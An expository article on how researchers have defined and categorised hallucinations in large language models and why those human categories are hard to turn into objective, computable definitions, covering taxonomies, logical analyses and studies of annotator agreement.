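# Why human categories of AI hallucination are hard to turn into objective definitions that a program can apply

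## What researchers mean by hallucination and what a definition in code requires

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is output from a model that sounds plausible but is false, or that goes beyond the material the user supplied. The term applies mostly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Examples include invented citations, wrong dates and summaries that add facts missing from the original article. Researchers have sorted these errors into categories, and developers want programs to apply the categories to millions of outputs, too many for people to read. However, the categories describe how a human reader would judge a text, which is hard to write down as a procedure.

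*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an example. A language model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London, and is asked where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination, because the answer contradicts the passage and so lacks faithfulness to it. A researcher who works on open-domain question answering, where questions come without an accompanying document, might not, because the answer is factually correct about the world. The two researchers disagree because they use different references, meaning whatever one checks an output against.

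Choosing the passage as the reference settles most of this dispute, but people still have to interpret it. One of the answer's two claims is that Holmes is fictional, which the passage neither states nor denies. The other, about his address, contradicts the passage only if "lives at" refers to a real house. Someone who reads the passage as a remark about the stories will find no conflict.

### How a model produces an answer

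A language model does not look its answers up in a store of checked facts. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one, the model appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a question $x$ is therefore a product of steps, each conditional on the tokens before it:

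$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Developers usually restrict which tokens a model can choose from at each step. The survey *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) lists two common methods. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. As an invented example, suppose a model continuing "The capital of Australia is" assigns a probability of 0.6 to Canberra, 0.3 to Sydney and 0.1 to Melbourne. With p at 0.9, top-p sampling drops Melbourne. After the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the model answers "Sydney" one time in three. The same computation produces both the true answer and the false one, and no step in it checks whether an answer is true.

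OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, a co-author of the paper, and got three different titles, all wrong. Anyone defining hallucination has to decide whether to label each answer separately or to label the model's tendency to give varying answers to that question. These are different quantities that need different data.

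### From mistranslation to general falsehood

The term "hallucination" had a favourable meaning in AI at first. Around 2000, computer vision researchers used it for adding plausible pixels to a blurred image, which was their goal (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024, *AI Hallucinations*).

In machine translation, "hallucination" came to mean a fault. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained translation systems on one kind of text and tested them on another. Given the German for "Look around you", a line from film subtitles, a neural system trained on translations of the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", and one trained on software documentation produced "Switches to paused". An older statistical system, trained on medical text, left German words in its output ("Schaue by dich around"), so any reader could see it had failed. The neural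 output was worse because it was fluent, and Koehn and Knowles warned that "hallucinated content" would mislead people who used translation to get the gist of a text. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) turned the passing phrase into a technical term for translations "completely untethered from the source material".

Summarisation researchers then made the standard much stricter. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted a summary as hallucinated if any stretch of it lacked support in the document, unless that stretch was a paraphrase or something a reader could infer. One article in their data describes how Zac Goldsmith became the Conservative candidate for mayor of London but never mentions the year of the election. A model's summary correctly added "2016", which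 counts as a hallucination under this definition. So does the "2016" in the professionally written summary used as the reference answer. Maynez and colleagues noted that the field had no consensus on whether a summary may add true background. They favoured allowing it, so their definition labels some text they considered good as hallucinated.

By this point the word covered several standards. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the most inclusive definition as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and justifies the term by analogy with psychology, where a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real. It adds that definitions vary by task. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) distinguishes two kinds. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when a user instructs the model to rely only on a given context and the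 model makes up something extra. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world, made without reference to any given context. Neither definition covers the Holmes answer, although each seems to match one researcher's side of that dispute. The open-domain definition excludes the answer because the model was given a passage, and the closed-domain definition excludes it because nobody told the model to use only that passage.

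Researchers now tend to use "hallucination" for false statements in general, though usage is not uniform. OpenAI's 2025 article first describes hallucinations as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", and then as "plausible but false statements". In its table of test results, the article equates the hallucination rate with the error rate, the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. This measure leaves out both confidence and plausibility, presumably because a scoring program can count wrong answers more easily than it can identify plausible ones.

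### Two reviews of usage

To find out how widespread the inconsistency is, Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen bibliographic databases for papers from January 2013 to October 2023. Of the 3,753 records they obtained, 333 defined AI hallucination for language models, either directly or through another paper. Their main conclusion is that no consistent definition exists and that the characteristics people attach to the word sometimes contradict each other. They found hardly any definitions outside computer science from before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but health papers alone account for 82 of the final collection.

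Many of the 333 definitions are borrowed, so the figure overstates the number of independent attempts. For the earliest entry, the reviewers turned an observation by Koehn and Knowles, about fluent but unrelated translations from their systems, into a definition. The reviewers also used ChatGPT 3.5, which can itself hallucinate, to extract the key points for each field of application. The individual definitions are better evidence than those summaries, and they support the reviewers' conclusion. One entry defines hallucination as a translation containing more information than a reference text. Another requires false statements, and another requires output unfaithful to the training data. A 2022 health paper requires the model to assert something inaccurate that it "falsely believes to be correct".

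In the second review, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2024) audited 103 publications in natural language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reports that they, too, found the definition shifting. They also found a gap between what researchers mean by the term and what people affected by hallucinations experience. The audit of conference papers in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem persists.

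The four definitions just described are hard to turn into code mainly because of the information a program would need to apply them. The first requires a reference text, the second a complete account of what is true, the third the model's training data, and the fourth access to the model's beliefs. An ordinary user could supply only the reference text as a file. Inconsistent vocabulary is a less serious problem. It does not by itself prevent anyone from writing a program, because two groups that use a word differently can each write good code for their own meaning.

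### What a definition in code requires

An operational definition is a procedure that yields a label or a number from stated inputs. For hallucination, the simplest form is a function

$$h(x, y, R) \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the output and $R$ the reference, and where 1 means "hallucinated". Writing such a function imposes four conditions. Its author must name every input, so that nothing relevant stays in the labeller's head. Each input must exist as data. The function must return the same label whenever it receives the same inputs. And nobody may have to exercise judgement while it runs.

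The last condition allows plenty of judgement beforehand. Somebody must choose the reference and write the rule, and others may dispute those choices. But the choices must be complete before the first output arrives, so that a critic can inspect them and a second laboratory can copy them. Liu and colleagues build their definition on this idea by asking evaluators to specify in advance what counts as true.

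Most of the definitions above fail one of the four conditions. "Plausible" and "nonsensical" describe a reader's reaction but don't specify which reader. Maynez and colleagues look for support in a definite reference, the document, but they exempt whatever a reader could infer, so someone must decide how much inference to allow. A doctor will infer more from a medical report than a layman will. When a definition leaves such judgements open, people or a language model tend to make them, as the *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows. For open-domain hallucination, OpenAI staff gathered outputs that had drawn complaints about their accuracy, reviewed them, and built a set of correct facts "where it was possible to do so", so people made the judgement before the program ran. For closed-domain hallucination, they relied partly on human evaluation and partly on GPT-4 as the classifier, which applied whatever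 standard it had absorbed in training.

### Three senses of "objective"

People who ask for an objective definition of hallucination may want it to be repeatable, so that the same inputs always get the same label; independent of the reader, so that the label does not depend on who is judging; or computable, so that a machine can produce the label. A definition can easily have some of these properties without the others.

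The System Hallucination Scale, the instrument that Müller and colleagues developed, is computable without being independent of the reader. After a session with a chatbot, the user rates ten statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The statements come in five pairs, one favourable and one unfavourable, and published code turns each pair into a score

$$s = \frac{p - n}{4}$$

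where $p$ is the rating of the favourable statement and $n$ that of the unfavourable one. The overall result is the mean of the five scores. Suppose one user strongly agrees that the response was factually reliable and strongly disagrees that the model often fabricated information. The score for factual accuracy is (2 − (−2))/4 = 1. Another user reads the same response, has doubts, and enters −1 and +1, for a score of −0.5. The code has made no mistake in either case, and it will return the same scores from the same ratings for ever. The difference lies entirely in the readers. Müller and colleagues say as much: the scale measures perceived reliability, and they state outright that it is not a hallucination detector.

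A claim about what Julius Caesar ate on his twentieth birthday is the reverse case. It is true or false whatever any reader thinks, but no program can label it because the data do not exist. A procedure can also be fully automatic but not repeatable. If a developer asks a language model to judge outputs and lets it sample its verdict as described above, it may label the same text a hallucination in one run but not in another.

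### Reliability and validity

A rule can have all three properties and still be a poor definition. For example, a program could compare the model's answer with an answer key, character by character, and mark any difference as a hallucination. It would return the same result every time, for every user, in a fraction of a second. But if the key reads "221B Baker Street", it would flag "221B Baker St." as a hallucination, even though both are the same address.

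Psychologists and survey researchers distinguish reliability from validity. A label is reliable to the extent that separate labellers, or repeated measurements, give the same result, and valid to the extent that it measures what its designers meant it to measure. For example, careful labellers could all agree that the "2016" in the Goldsmith summary does not occur in the article. Their label would be highly reliable, and it would be valid as a measure of faithfulness but not of factual error, because the year is correct.

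Müller and colleagues' study is an example of reliability without demonstrated validity. Across 386 evaluations by 193 participants, their scale had a high Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how consistently the items of a questionnaire vary together) of .87. They acknowledge that their deliberately tricky prompts made a high figure easier to reach. They have not compared the scores with any independent measure of hallucination, and they point out that users cannot report errors they do not detect, so a model whose errors are convincing would score well. They also do not report agreement between raters, because each rating records one person's impression, which a second person cannot confirm. That is reasonable for a scale of impressions, but a label meant to describe the text itself should at least be one that labellers agree on.

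Raw agreement flatters labellers, since two people who tossed coins would agree half the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Suppose two labellers label the same 100 outputs, each marks 50 as hallucinated, and they agree on 90. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for "hallucinated" plus 0.5 × 0.5 for "not hallucinated", or 0.5. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

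The correction matters most when hallucinations are rare. If the same two labellers again agree on 90 outputs out of 100, but each marks only 10 as hallucinated, chance agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. Both labellers flagged the same five outputs, and each flagged five more that the other did not. A report of "90% agreement" would not show that they disagreed about 10 of the 15 outputs that at least one of them flagged.

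## The categories people use to sort hallucinations

In many studies, labellers record what kind of hallucination an output contains, as well as whether it contains one. The kind matters to developers because a program that misreports a document it was given needs a different fix from one that invents a bookshop. But the same terms often mean different things in different published sets of categories, and nearly all of the categories require some judgment from the labeller.

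### Contradicting the source and going beyond it

The best-known pair of categories comes from summarisation. Maynez and colleagues called a hallucination intrinsic if the model built it from material in the document, and extrinsic if the model added material from elsewhere. One system's summary of the article about Zac Goldsmith mentioned "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This is intrinsic because Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article, though nothing there confirms that he had held the office. Another system's summary mentioned "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The name is extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article. To apply these categories, a labeller has to guess how the error came about, because they depend on where the model got its words.

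*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* kept both words but defined them by their logical relation to the source instead of their origin. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while the source can neither support nor contradict an extrinsic one. If an article says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019, and a summary gives the year as 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the article reports that trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started but does not mention China, the claim "China has already started clinical trials" is extrinsic. The labeller must decide how much the source implies and what counts as the source, which depends on the task. The source is the document in summarisation, a table when a program turns data into text, and the conversation so far in dialogue. In question answering it is usually world knowledge, so an intrinsic hallucination there is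 a factual error.

Switching from the older definition to the newer one moves some outputs between categories. "Former London mayor" becomes extrinsic, because the article does not rule out that Khan was once mayor. "Nigel" becomes intrinsic, at least for a reader who assumes that the summary is about the man the article calls Zac. This makes old and new counts hard to compare. Maynez and colleagues found intrinsic hallucinations in 7.4% of the BBC's own summaries and extrinsic ones in 73.1%, and converting those figures to the newer definition would require relabelling the summaries.

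### Fact, faithfulness and conflict

Chatbots often have no source document to contradict, so *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed two broader categories. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. Faithfulness hallucinations are inconsistent with the user's instructions, the supplied context, or the rest of the output. The examples below come from the survey.

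| Category | Example | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | Thomas Edison invented the telephone | Which record settles the matter |
| Factual fabrication (unverifiable) | Building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger" | How long to search before giving up |
| Factual fabrication (overclaim) | People widely recognise the tower's construction as the start of green architecture | Whether a broad consensus exists |
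| Instruction inconsistency | Asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, the model answers "Paris" | What the user wanted |
| Context inconsistency | A passage puts the source of the Nile in Africa's Great Lakes region; the summary puts it in mountain ranges | Whether both descriptions could be true |
| Logical inconsistency | 2x = 8, therefore x = 3 | Almost nothing |

Even the factual categories need interpretation. In another example from Huang and colleagues, a user asks who "is credited with" the invention of the light bulb and the model names Edison. They count this as a hallucination because he was not its sole inventor, but many people do credit Edison, so the answer is true if the question is taken literally. Their definition of instruction inconsistency refers to the user's "actual intention" and excludes malicious instructions, so the labeller has to assess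 the user's motives as well as the text. They also add to the older definition of extrinsic hallucination, requiring that neither the source nor external knowledge bases can verify the output. Under this definition, the true "2016" in the Goldsmith summary is no longer a hallucination, since anyone can look up the date of the election.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, sort hallucinations by what they conflict with:

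- An input-conflicting hallucination departs from what the user supplied. A user asks for a summary of a text about "my friend Hill", and the model writes about Lucas.
- A context-conflicting hallucination departs from the model's own earlier output. An answer about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, begins with Adam Silver and ends with Stern, a former commissioner.
- A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts established world knowledge, or cannot be verified by it. A model names Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, who was in fact the son of Dulce of Barcelona.

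A person applying these categories has to decide what the user meant, whether a change of name is a slip or a change of subject, and which body of knowledge counts as established. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Huang and colleagues' faithfulness category merges the input and context types and adds logical inconsistency.

The word "conflicting" is misleading for some hallucinations. When Zhang and colleagues gave a model several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple his mentor had returned to, it named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mention. They call this input-conflicting, although the answer contradicts nothing in the input. They also count all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting. They acknowledge that many people would exempt things like an idea for a research paper, but say they adopted the rule to get a clear and actionable standard.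 The rule is clearer, but it doesn't specify which sources a labeller should search before declaring something unverifiable, and they concede that choosing the right knowledge source for a given answer is hard.

### Named types and degrees of alarm

Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, first sort hallucinations by whether the prompt is true. A "factual mirage" distorts a true prompt, and a "silver lining" elaborates on a false one. Each can be intrinsic or extrinsic, but these words have yet another meaning here. An intrinsic factual mirage is a correct answer with superfluous additions, such as the remark that Paris is also the world's fashion capital. An extrinsic one departs from fact, as in the claim that the Eiffel Tower marked the centenary of the "European Civil War".

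Silver linings are classed as intrinsic or extrinsic by how convincing the story is, so the labeller has to judge how persuasive a reader would find it. Told falsely that mobile phone numbers "go public this month", a model offered a thin explanation about a right-to-information policy, which is intrinsic. Told falsely that Kamala Harris was marrying Elon Musk, a model described a wedding with fifty guests at which her ex-husband played the saxophone, which is extrinsic.

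Rawte and colleagues also name six types by subject matter:

- Numeric nuisance: a model reports roughly 600 layoffs at Twitter instead of 200.
- Acronym ambiguity: a model expands RLHF, the training method "Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback", as "Reward-free Learning from Human Feedback".
- Generated golem: a model invents an earthquake rescuer called Hasan Cetin.
- Virtual voice: a model makes up a quotation from the head of Pfizer.
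- Geographic erratum: a model places the Pentagon in India.
- Time wrap: a model has President Barack Obama ruling out sending troops to the war in Ukraine.

These categories are easy to picture, but their boundaries are unclear. The example of the invented rescuer also includes an invented quotation, so it fits under virtual voice too. Classifying the Obama example depends on which war the prompt means, because fighting in eastern Ukraine began in 2014, when he was president.

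Finally, labellers grade each hallucination by severity. Mild ones have only a superficial impact, and Rawte and colleagues include wrong numbers and acronyms in this grade. Moderate ones introduce fictitious or tangential facts, like the story about phone numbers. Alarming ones add material radically unlike the topic of the prompt. Labellers graded the wedding story as alarming even though it stays on topic. Presumably its confident detail alarmed them, but the definition does not mention that.

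### One word for two sets of outputs

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) try to separate hallucination entirely from factual error. They keep the terms "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" from the survey, led by Ji, that popularised the contradicts-or-goes-beyond definitions, but they change what the terms mean. An extrinsic hallucination is now output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and that the input can neither support nor refute. An intrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the input, and this now includes output that the input merely fails to support.

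Their examples show how far this definition departs from ordinary usage. A model whose training data end in September 2023 outputs that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By late 2024 this is false, but it is not a hallucination because it matches the training data. A second model is given a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. Asked where they took place according to the document, it outputs "Paris", which is true but is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document. A third model generates a description of the stock of Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookshop in Hong Kong, which is an extrinsic hallucination.

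The table applies the three definitions to phrases from summaries of the Goldsmith article. The labels in the first column come from Maynez and colleagues, and the others follow from the wording of the later definitions.

| Phrase | Maynez and colleagues | *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
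| "Nigel" Goldsmith | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| "2016" | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |

The phrase about Khan also meets Bang and colleagues' definition of an extrinsic hallucination, unless something in the training data supports it, so their two categories overlap.

Both meanings are in current use. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026), a study of software design diagrams, defines extrinsic hallucinations as those that cannot be verified against the source. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) tests for extrinsic hallucinations with the HalluLens questions, and for intrinsic ones partly with reading-comprehension questions that the accompanying passage does not answer. If a model answers such a question anyway, the passage usually neither supports nor contradicts the answer, so the older definition would call many of these "intrinsic"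 test cases extrinsic. Comparing detection rates for "extrinsic hallucination" across these two papers would therefore mean comparing different things. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) sorts benchmarks by the definition each uses. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with "training data or reality", which covers both the Tokyo and Storyhouse answers.

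Bang and colleagues have a good reason to define hallucination by a model's training data rather than by factual error. The training data are a definite body of text, whereas judging factual error takes an outside authority that people may dispute. However, outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so the benchmark uses Wikipedia as a substitute, on the assumption that developers trained on it. One language model writes questions and answers from Wikipedia pages, and a second compares the tested model's replies with those answers. Any reply that the second model judges incorrect or unverifiable counts as a hallucination. But under Bang and colleagues' definition, content is not hallucinated if any part of the training data supports it. If a model repeats a mistake from a web page in its training data, and Wikipedia has the fact right, the test counts the reply as a hallucination even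 though it isn't one under the definition.

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) also uses the training data as a reference, and classes even a true statement as a factual hallucination if no training instance supports it. Taken literally, this definition would class ordinary, correct inferences as hallucinations. Suppose one training document gives an architect's year of birth and another gives the year her bridge opened. If a model correctly works out her age at the opening, neither document supports that answer by itself.

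### Where the definitions differ

*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. It found that definitions differ in three ways. The grounding criterion is what the output is checked against, which can be the input, external knowledge, or the output itself for consistency. The verifiability standard is whether an output must contradict that reference to count as a hallucination, or only lack support from it. Granularity is how many types of error the definition recognises.

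Faithfulness to the input was by far the most common grounding criterion. Only seven papers used external knowledge, and in 11 the reviewers could not tell what the labellers had checked against. This is partly because 31 of the evaluations concerned summarisation, which always has an input. On granularity, 24 papers treated hallucination as a single phenomenon and 20 used several types. The rest used a yes-or-no label or were unclear. Schmidtová and colleagues give no counts for the verifiability standard because the papers were generally too vague about it. This omission is serious because the standard determines whether a true but unsupported "2016" counts as an error.

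### Van Deemter's logical analysis

In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) tries to define these categories more carefully. He begins with a task much simpler than chatting, in which a program receives structured data and must express all of it in words. Suppose the data describe a restaurant x as Italian and cheap. We can ask whether a sentence the program produces follows from the data, and whether the data follow from the sentence. If neither follows from the other, it also matters whether they contradict each other.

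Van Deemter compares the scheme that separates contradicting the input from going beyond it with a 2020 scheme by Dušek and Kasner. Dušek and Kasner defined hallucination as output that does not follow from the input, and omission as input that does not follow from the output.

| Relation | Output follows from input | Input follows from output | Example output | Dušek and Kasner | *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* |
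|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | Yes | Yes | "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" | No error | No error |
| Too weak | Yes | No | "x is an Italian restaurant" | Omission | No label |
| Too strong | No | Yes | "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | Hallucination | Extrinsic |
| Independent | No | No | "x is a veggie restaurant" | Both | Extrinsic |
| Contradictory | No | No | "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | Both | Intrinsic |

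Each scheme misses a distinction that the other makes. Dušek and Kasner give the same labels to the veggie restaurant and the Norwegian one, although only the second contradicts the data. Under the survey's definitions, the output that adds "veggie" gets the same label as the one that adds "veggie" and drops everything else, because there is no label for omissions. Van Deemter's five relations distinguish all of these cases. He also distinguishes outputs that are empty ("x is Italian or not") and outputs that contradict themselves ("x is a veggie steak restaurant").

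His synthesis suits a program well if the program can tell whether one text follows from another. For this he looks to natural language inference, the task of making that decision automatically. But "follows from" is precise only for formulas. If the data give a temperature above 22°C, it is unclear whether "It's a warm day" follows. A program that interprets words literally would label a forecast of "wall-to-wall sunshine" a hallucination, because there are no walls in the data. Even the steak restaurant example is contradictory only if one assumes that steak is meat.

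Van Deemter also notes that the analysis does not measure how much information an output adds or drops, or whether an error matters (to a doctor reading treatment advice, say). Topic does not affect the classification either, so "The cat is on the mat" falls in the same class as "x is a veggie restaurant". In a pilot study with advertisements, he and his colleagues found added claims that were highly probable given the data but did not strictly follow from it. They told annotators to overlook phrases like "amazing atmosphere", because nobody could easily prove them false in court. This may be sensible, but it means annotators are judging whether a claim is true in the world rather than whether it follows from the data.

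In summarisation, only half of the analysis applies. The summary should follow from the document, but the document should not follow from the summary, because the summary would then have to contain everything in the document. An open-ended question does not supply an input that the answer should follow from. One could treat all the training data as the input, but those data contradict each other, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so no output would count as a hallucination. Van Deemter notes that avoiding this would require a non-classical logic. Bang and colleagues avoid it more simply by asking whether any part of the training data supports the output, but under that test a falsehood does not count as a hallucination if somebody has posted it online.

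Van Deemter also considers outputs that mislead without containing anything false. For example, a weather forecast that omits an approaching hurricane leads listeners to infer that none is coming. Logics of belief and intention can describe such cases because they can represent what a hearer will conclude. But he says that no existing inference system could detect these cases, and he expects human annotators to disagree substantially about them as well.

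### A general argument and its weak points

These difficulties suggest a general argument about why programs struggle to apply the categories:

1. Each category is a relation between the output and something else: a source, the world, the user's intention or a reader's belief.
2. A program can apply the category only if that other thing is available as data and the relation is computable.
3. For open-ended text, at least one of those conditions fails.
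4. Any substitute that a program can compute picks out different outputs.

If all four premises hold, a program that claims to sort open-ended text into these categories is really sorting it by something else.

Most of the categories fit the first premise. Context inconsistency relates the output to a source, factual contradiction relates it to the world, instruction inconsistency relates it to what the user wanted, and silver linings depend partly on what a reader finds persuasive. Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination assumes a reference world, a view of which part of it is relevant, and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. Even Kim and colleagues' preferred definition, a confidently incorrect response, relates an answer to both the truth and the model's expressed confidence.

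Self-contradiction is the best counterexample to the premise that labeling a hallucination requires comparing the output with something else. A short algebra program can tell that 2x = 8 does not give x = 3 without knowing a source or the user's intentions. One could defend the premise by treating one part of the output as the source for another, but then a program would always have something to compare against. The premise therefore needs an exception for internal consistency, and the argument does not apply to that part of the taxonomies. The exception is fairly narrow, since even recognizing that the NBA answer contradicts itself requires knowing that Silver and Stern are different people and that the answer was not referring to a former commissioner.

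One objection to the second premise is that engineers built good spam filters without ever defining spam. *HAD* (2025) takes this approach to hallucination, training language models to apply a taxonomy of 11 fine-grained categories. Such a model learns from examples, needs no explicit rule, and may well sort many outputs correctly. But it learns to reproduce the labels in its training set, including whatever judgement went into them. *HAD* defines hallucination as output that "appears credible" but is incorrect or unfaithful, and the model can only learn a particular labeller's sense of what is credible. The premise is therefore too strong if "apply" means "estimate usefully", but plausible if it means "determine".

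Much of an open-ended answer is easy to check, which the third premise doesn't take into account. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that credits Haruki Murakami with the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature "for his masterful novels". The official list of winners shows that the prize went to Jon Fosse. In simulated worlds such as games, where the designer has specified every fact, a program can in principle check everything. But when Liu and colleagues extract claims to check from the Murakami example, they leave out the word "masterful". Somebody had to decide that it was not a claim worth judging, and Liu and colleagues accept that this step is a design decision. They also label claims "unknown" if nobody can evaluate them, whereas Zhang and colleagues would call those claims hallucinations. The premise is easier to defend if it is limited to the claim that most open-ended answers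 contain at least some material for which one of the conditions fails.

The fourth premise does not follow from the other three. All measurement uses substitutes (a thermometer shows the height of a column of liquid), and a substitute that was wrong on one output in a thousand would satisfy the premise but do little harm. Bang and colleagues report that their judging model was right about the correctness of answers 95.56% of the time, but that figure is for the comparison with answers drawn from Wikipedia. It does not measure how often Wikipedia and the training data differ. The errors may also be systematic. Kim and colleagues found that existing methods mostly measure expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination. Researchers therefore have to test each method separately to find out how much harm its substitute does.

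## How far human annotators agree

The argument that programs struggle to apply these categories depends on labellers needing judgement to do so. If careful people nearly always chose the same label, vague definitions would do little harm, because a program could learn the common standard from their labels. Published studies report agreement from chance level to almost perfect, and differences between the labelling tasks seem to explain most of that range.

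### FaithBench

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) deliberately collected difficult cases for *FaithBench*. They took passages that ten language models had summarised, ran five automatic detectors on the summaries, and kept those passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After they discarded garbled passages, 660 summaries of 66 passages remained. Eleven annotators labelled them, two or three to each summary. Most were specialists in hallucination detection, and half had published on the subject at leading conferences.

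The annotators marked and labeled every suspect passage. An "unwanted" hallucination is clear and unwelcome. A "benign" one is equally clear, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader would accept it. The true "2016" in the Goldsmith summary would presumably be benign. "Questionable" means that people may disagree. Each summary then received the worst label that the annotator had given to any part of it. From worst to best, the labels are "unwanted", "questionable", "benign" and "consistent".

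To measure agreement, Bao and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but also works when the number of annotators varies from item to item. Alpha was 0.748 for "consistent" against "unwanted", and 0.679 when "benign" summaries counted as consistent. At 0.679, annotators disagree about a third as often as they would by chance. Adding "questionable" as a third class lowered alpha to 0.58. Some of that drop follows from the definition of "questionable", since an annotator who chooses it is predicting that others will disagree.

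These figures presumably describe the labels after discussion. In the first round, when the annotators worked alone, alpha was as low as 0. In the second, they discussed their differences and were encouraged to keep their labels if they were confident, and agreement rose sharply. Bao and colleagues conclude that even experienced professionals miss hallucinations, so the low first-round agreement may partly reflect oversights rather than different standards. The same disagreement is recorded whether an annotator overlooks an invented date or sees it and thinks it harmless.

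Counting different labels also changes how the models compare. The table gives hallucination rates for five of the ten models, with each model's rank in brackets (1 is the lowest rate).

| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1) | 52% (1) | 66% (2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% (2) | 54% (2) | 62% (1) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% (3) | 56% (3) | 67% (4) |
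| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4) | 62% (5) | 84% (7) |
| Phi-3-mini | 64% (7) | 74% (7) | 79% (5) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination rate is 15 percentage points lower than Phi-3-mini's when only unwanted hallucinations are counted, but 5 points higher when benign ones are included, because the worst fault in 21% of its summaries was benign. The first column suits readers who welcome accurate background, and the last suits those who want summaries to contain only what is in the source. The exact ranks are less reliable than the rates. Each rate is based on 61 summaries, and third and fourth place in the first column differ by only one summary.

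Bao and colleagues chose these summaries because detectors disagreed about them, so all of these rates describe difficult summaries and would probably be lower for ordinary ones. The selection also helps to explain why the best detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and on clean summaries) of only 58%, when guessing would give 50%.

### Studies with high agreement

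Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), in *Halluscoring 2026*, report much higher agreement. Their competition in detecting hallucinations draws on a collection of 827 Arabic questions, each with answers from 17 models. Two people labelled every answer as hallucinated or not, and Cohen's kappa for each model was between 0.94 and 0.98. The labellers had a verified answer and supporting evidence for each question. They also had a rule for a common borderline case, which was to count a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty as an error but not a hallucination.

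One question asks when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and a model answers "In the year 1945". The year is right, but he graduated from Damascus University. A labeller who knew only the year might accept the answer. The official label is "hallucinated". The verified answer includes the correct university, which makes it easy to see that the model did not correct the false premise in the question.

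*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 4,000 Arabic questions and answers on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.92 on whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 on five broad types of error and 0.80 on 22 fine types. Agreement was lower on the fine types because some are similar, such as "unsupported claim" and "over-specific addition".

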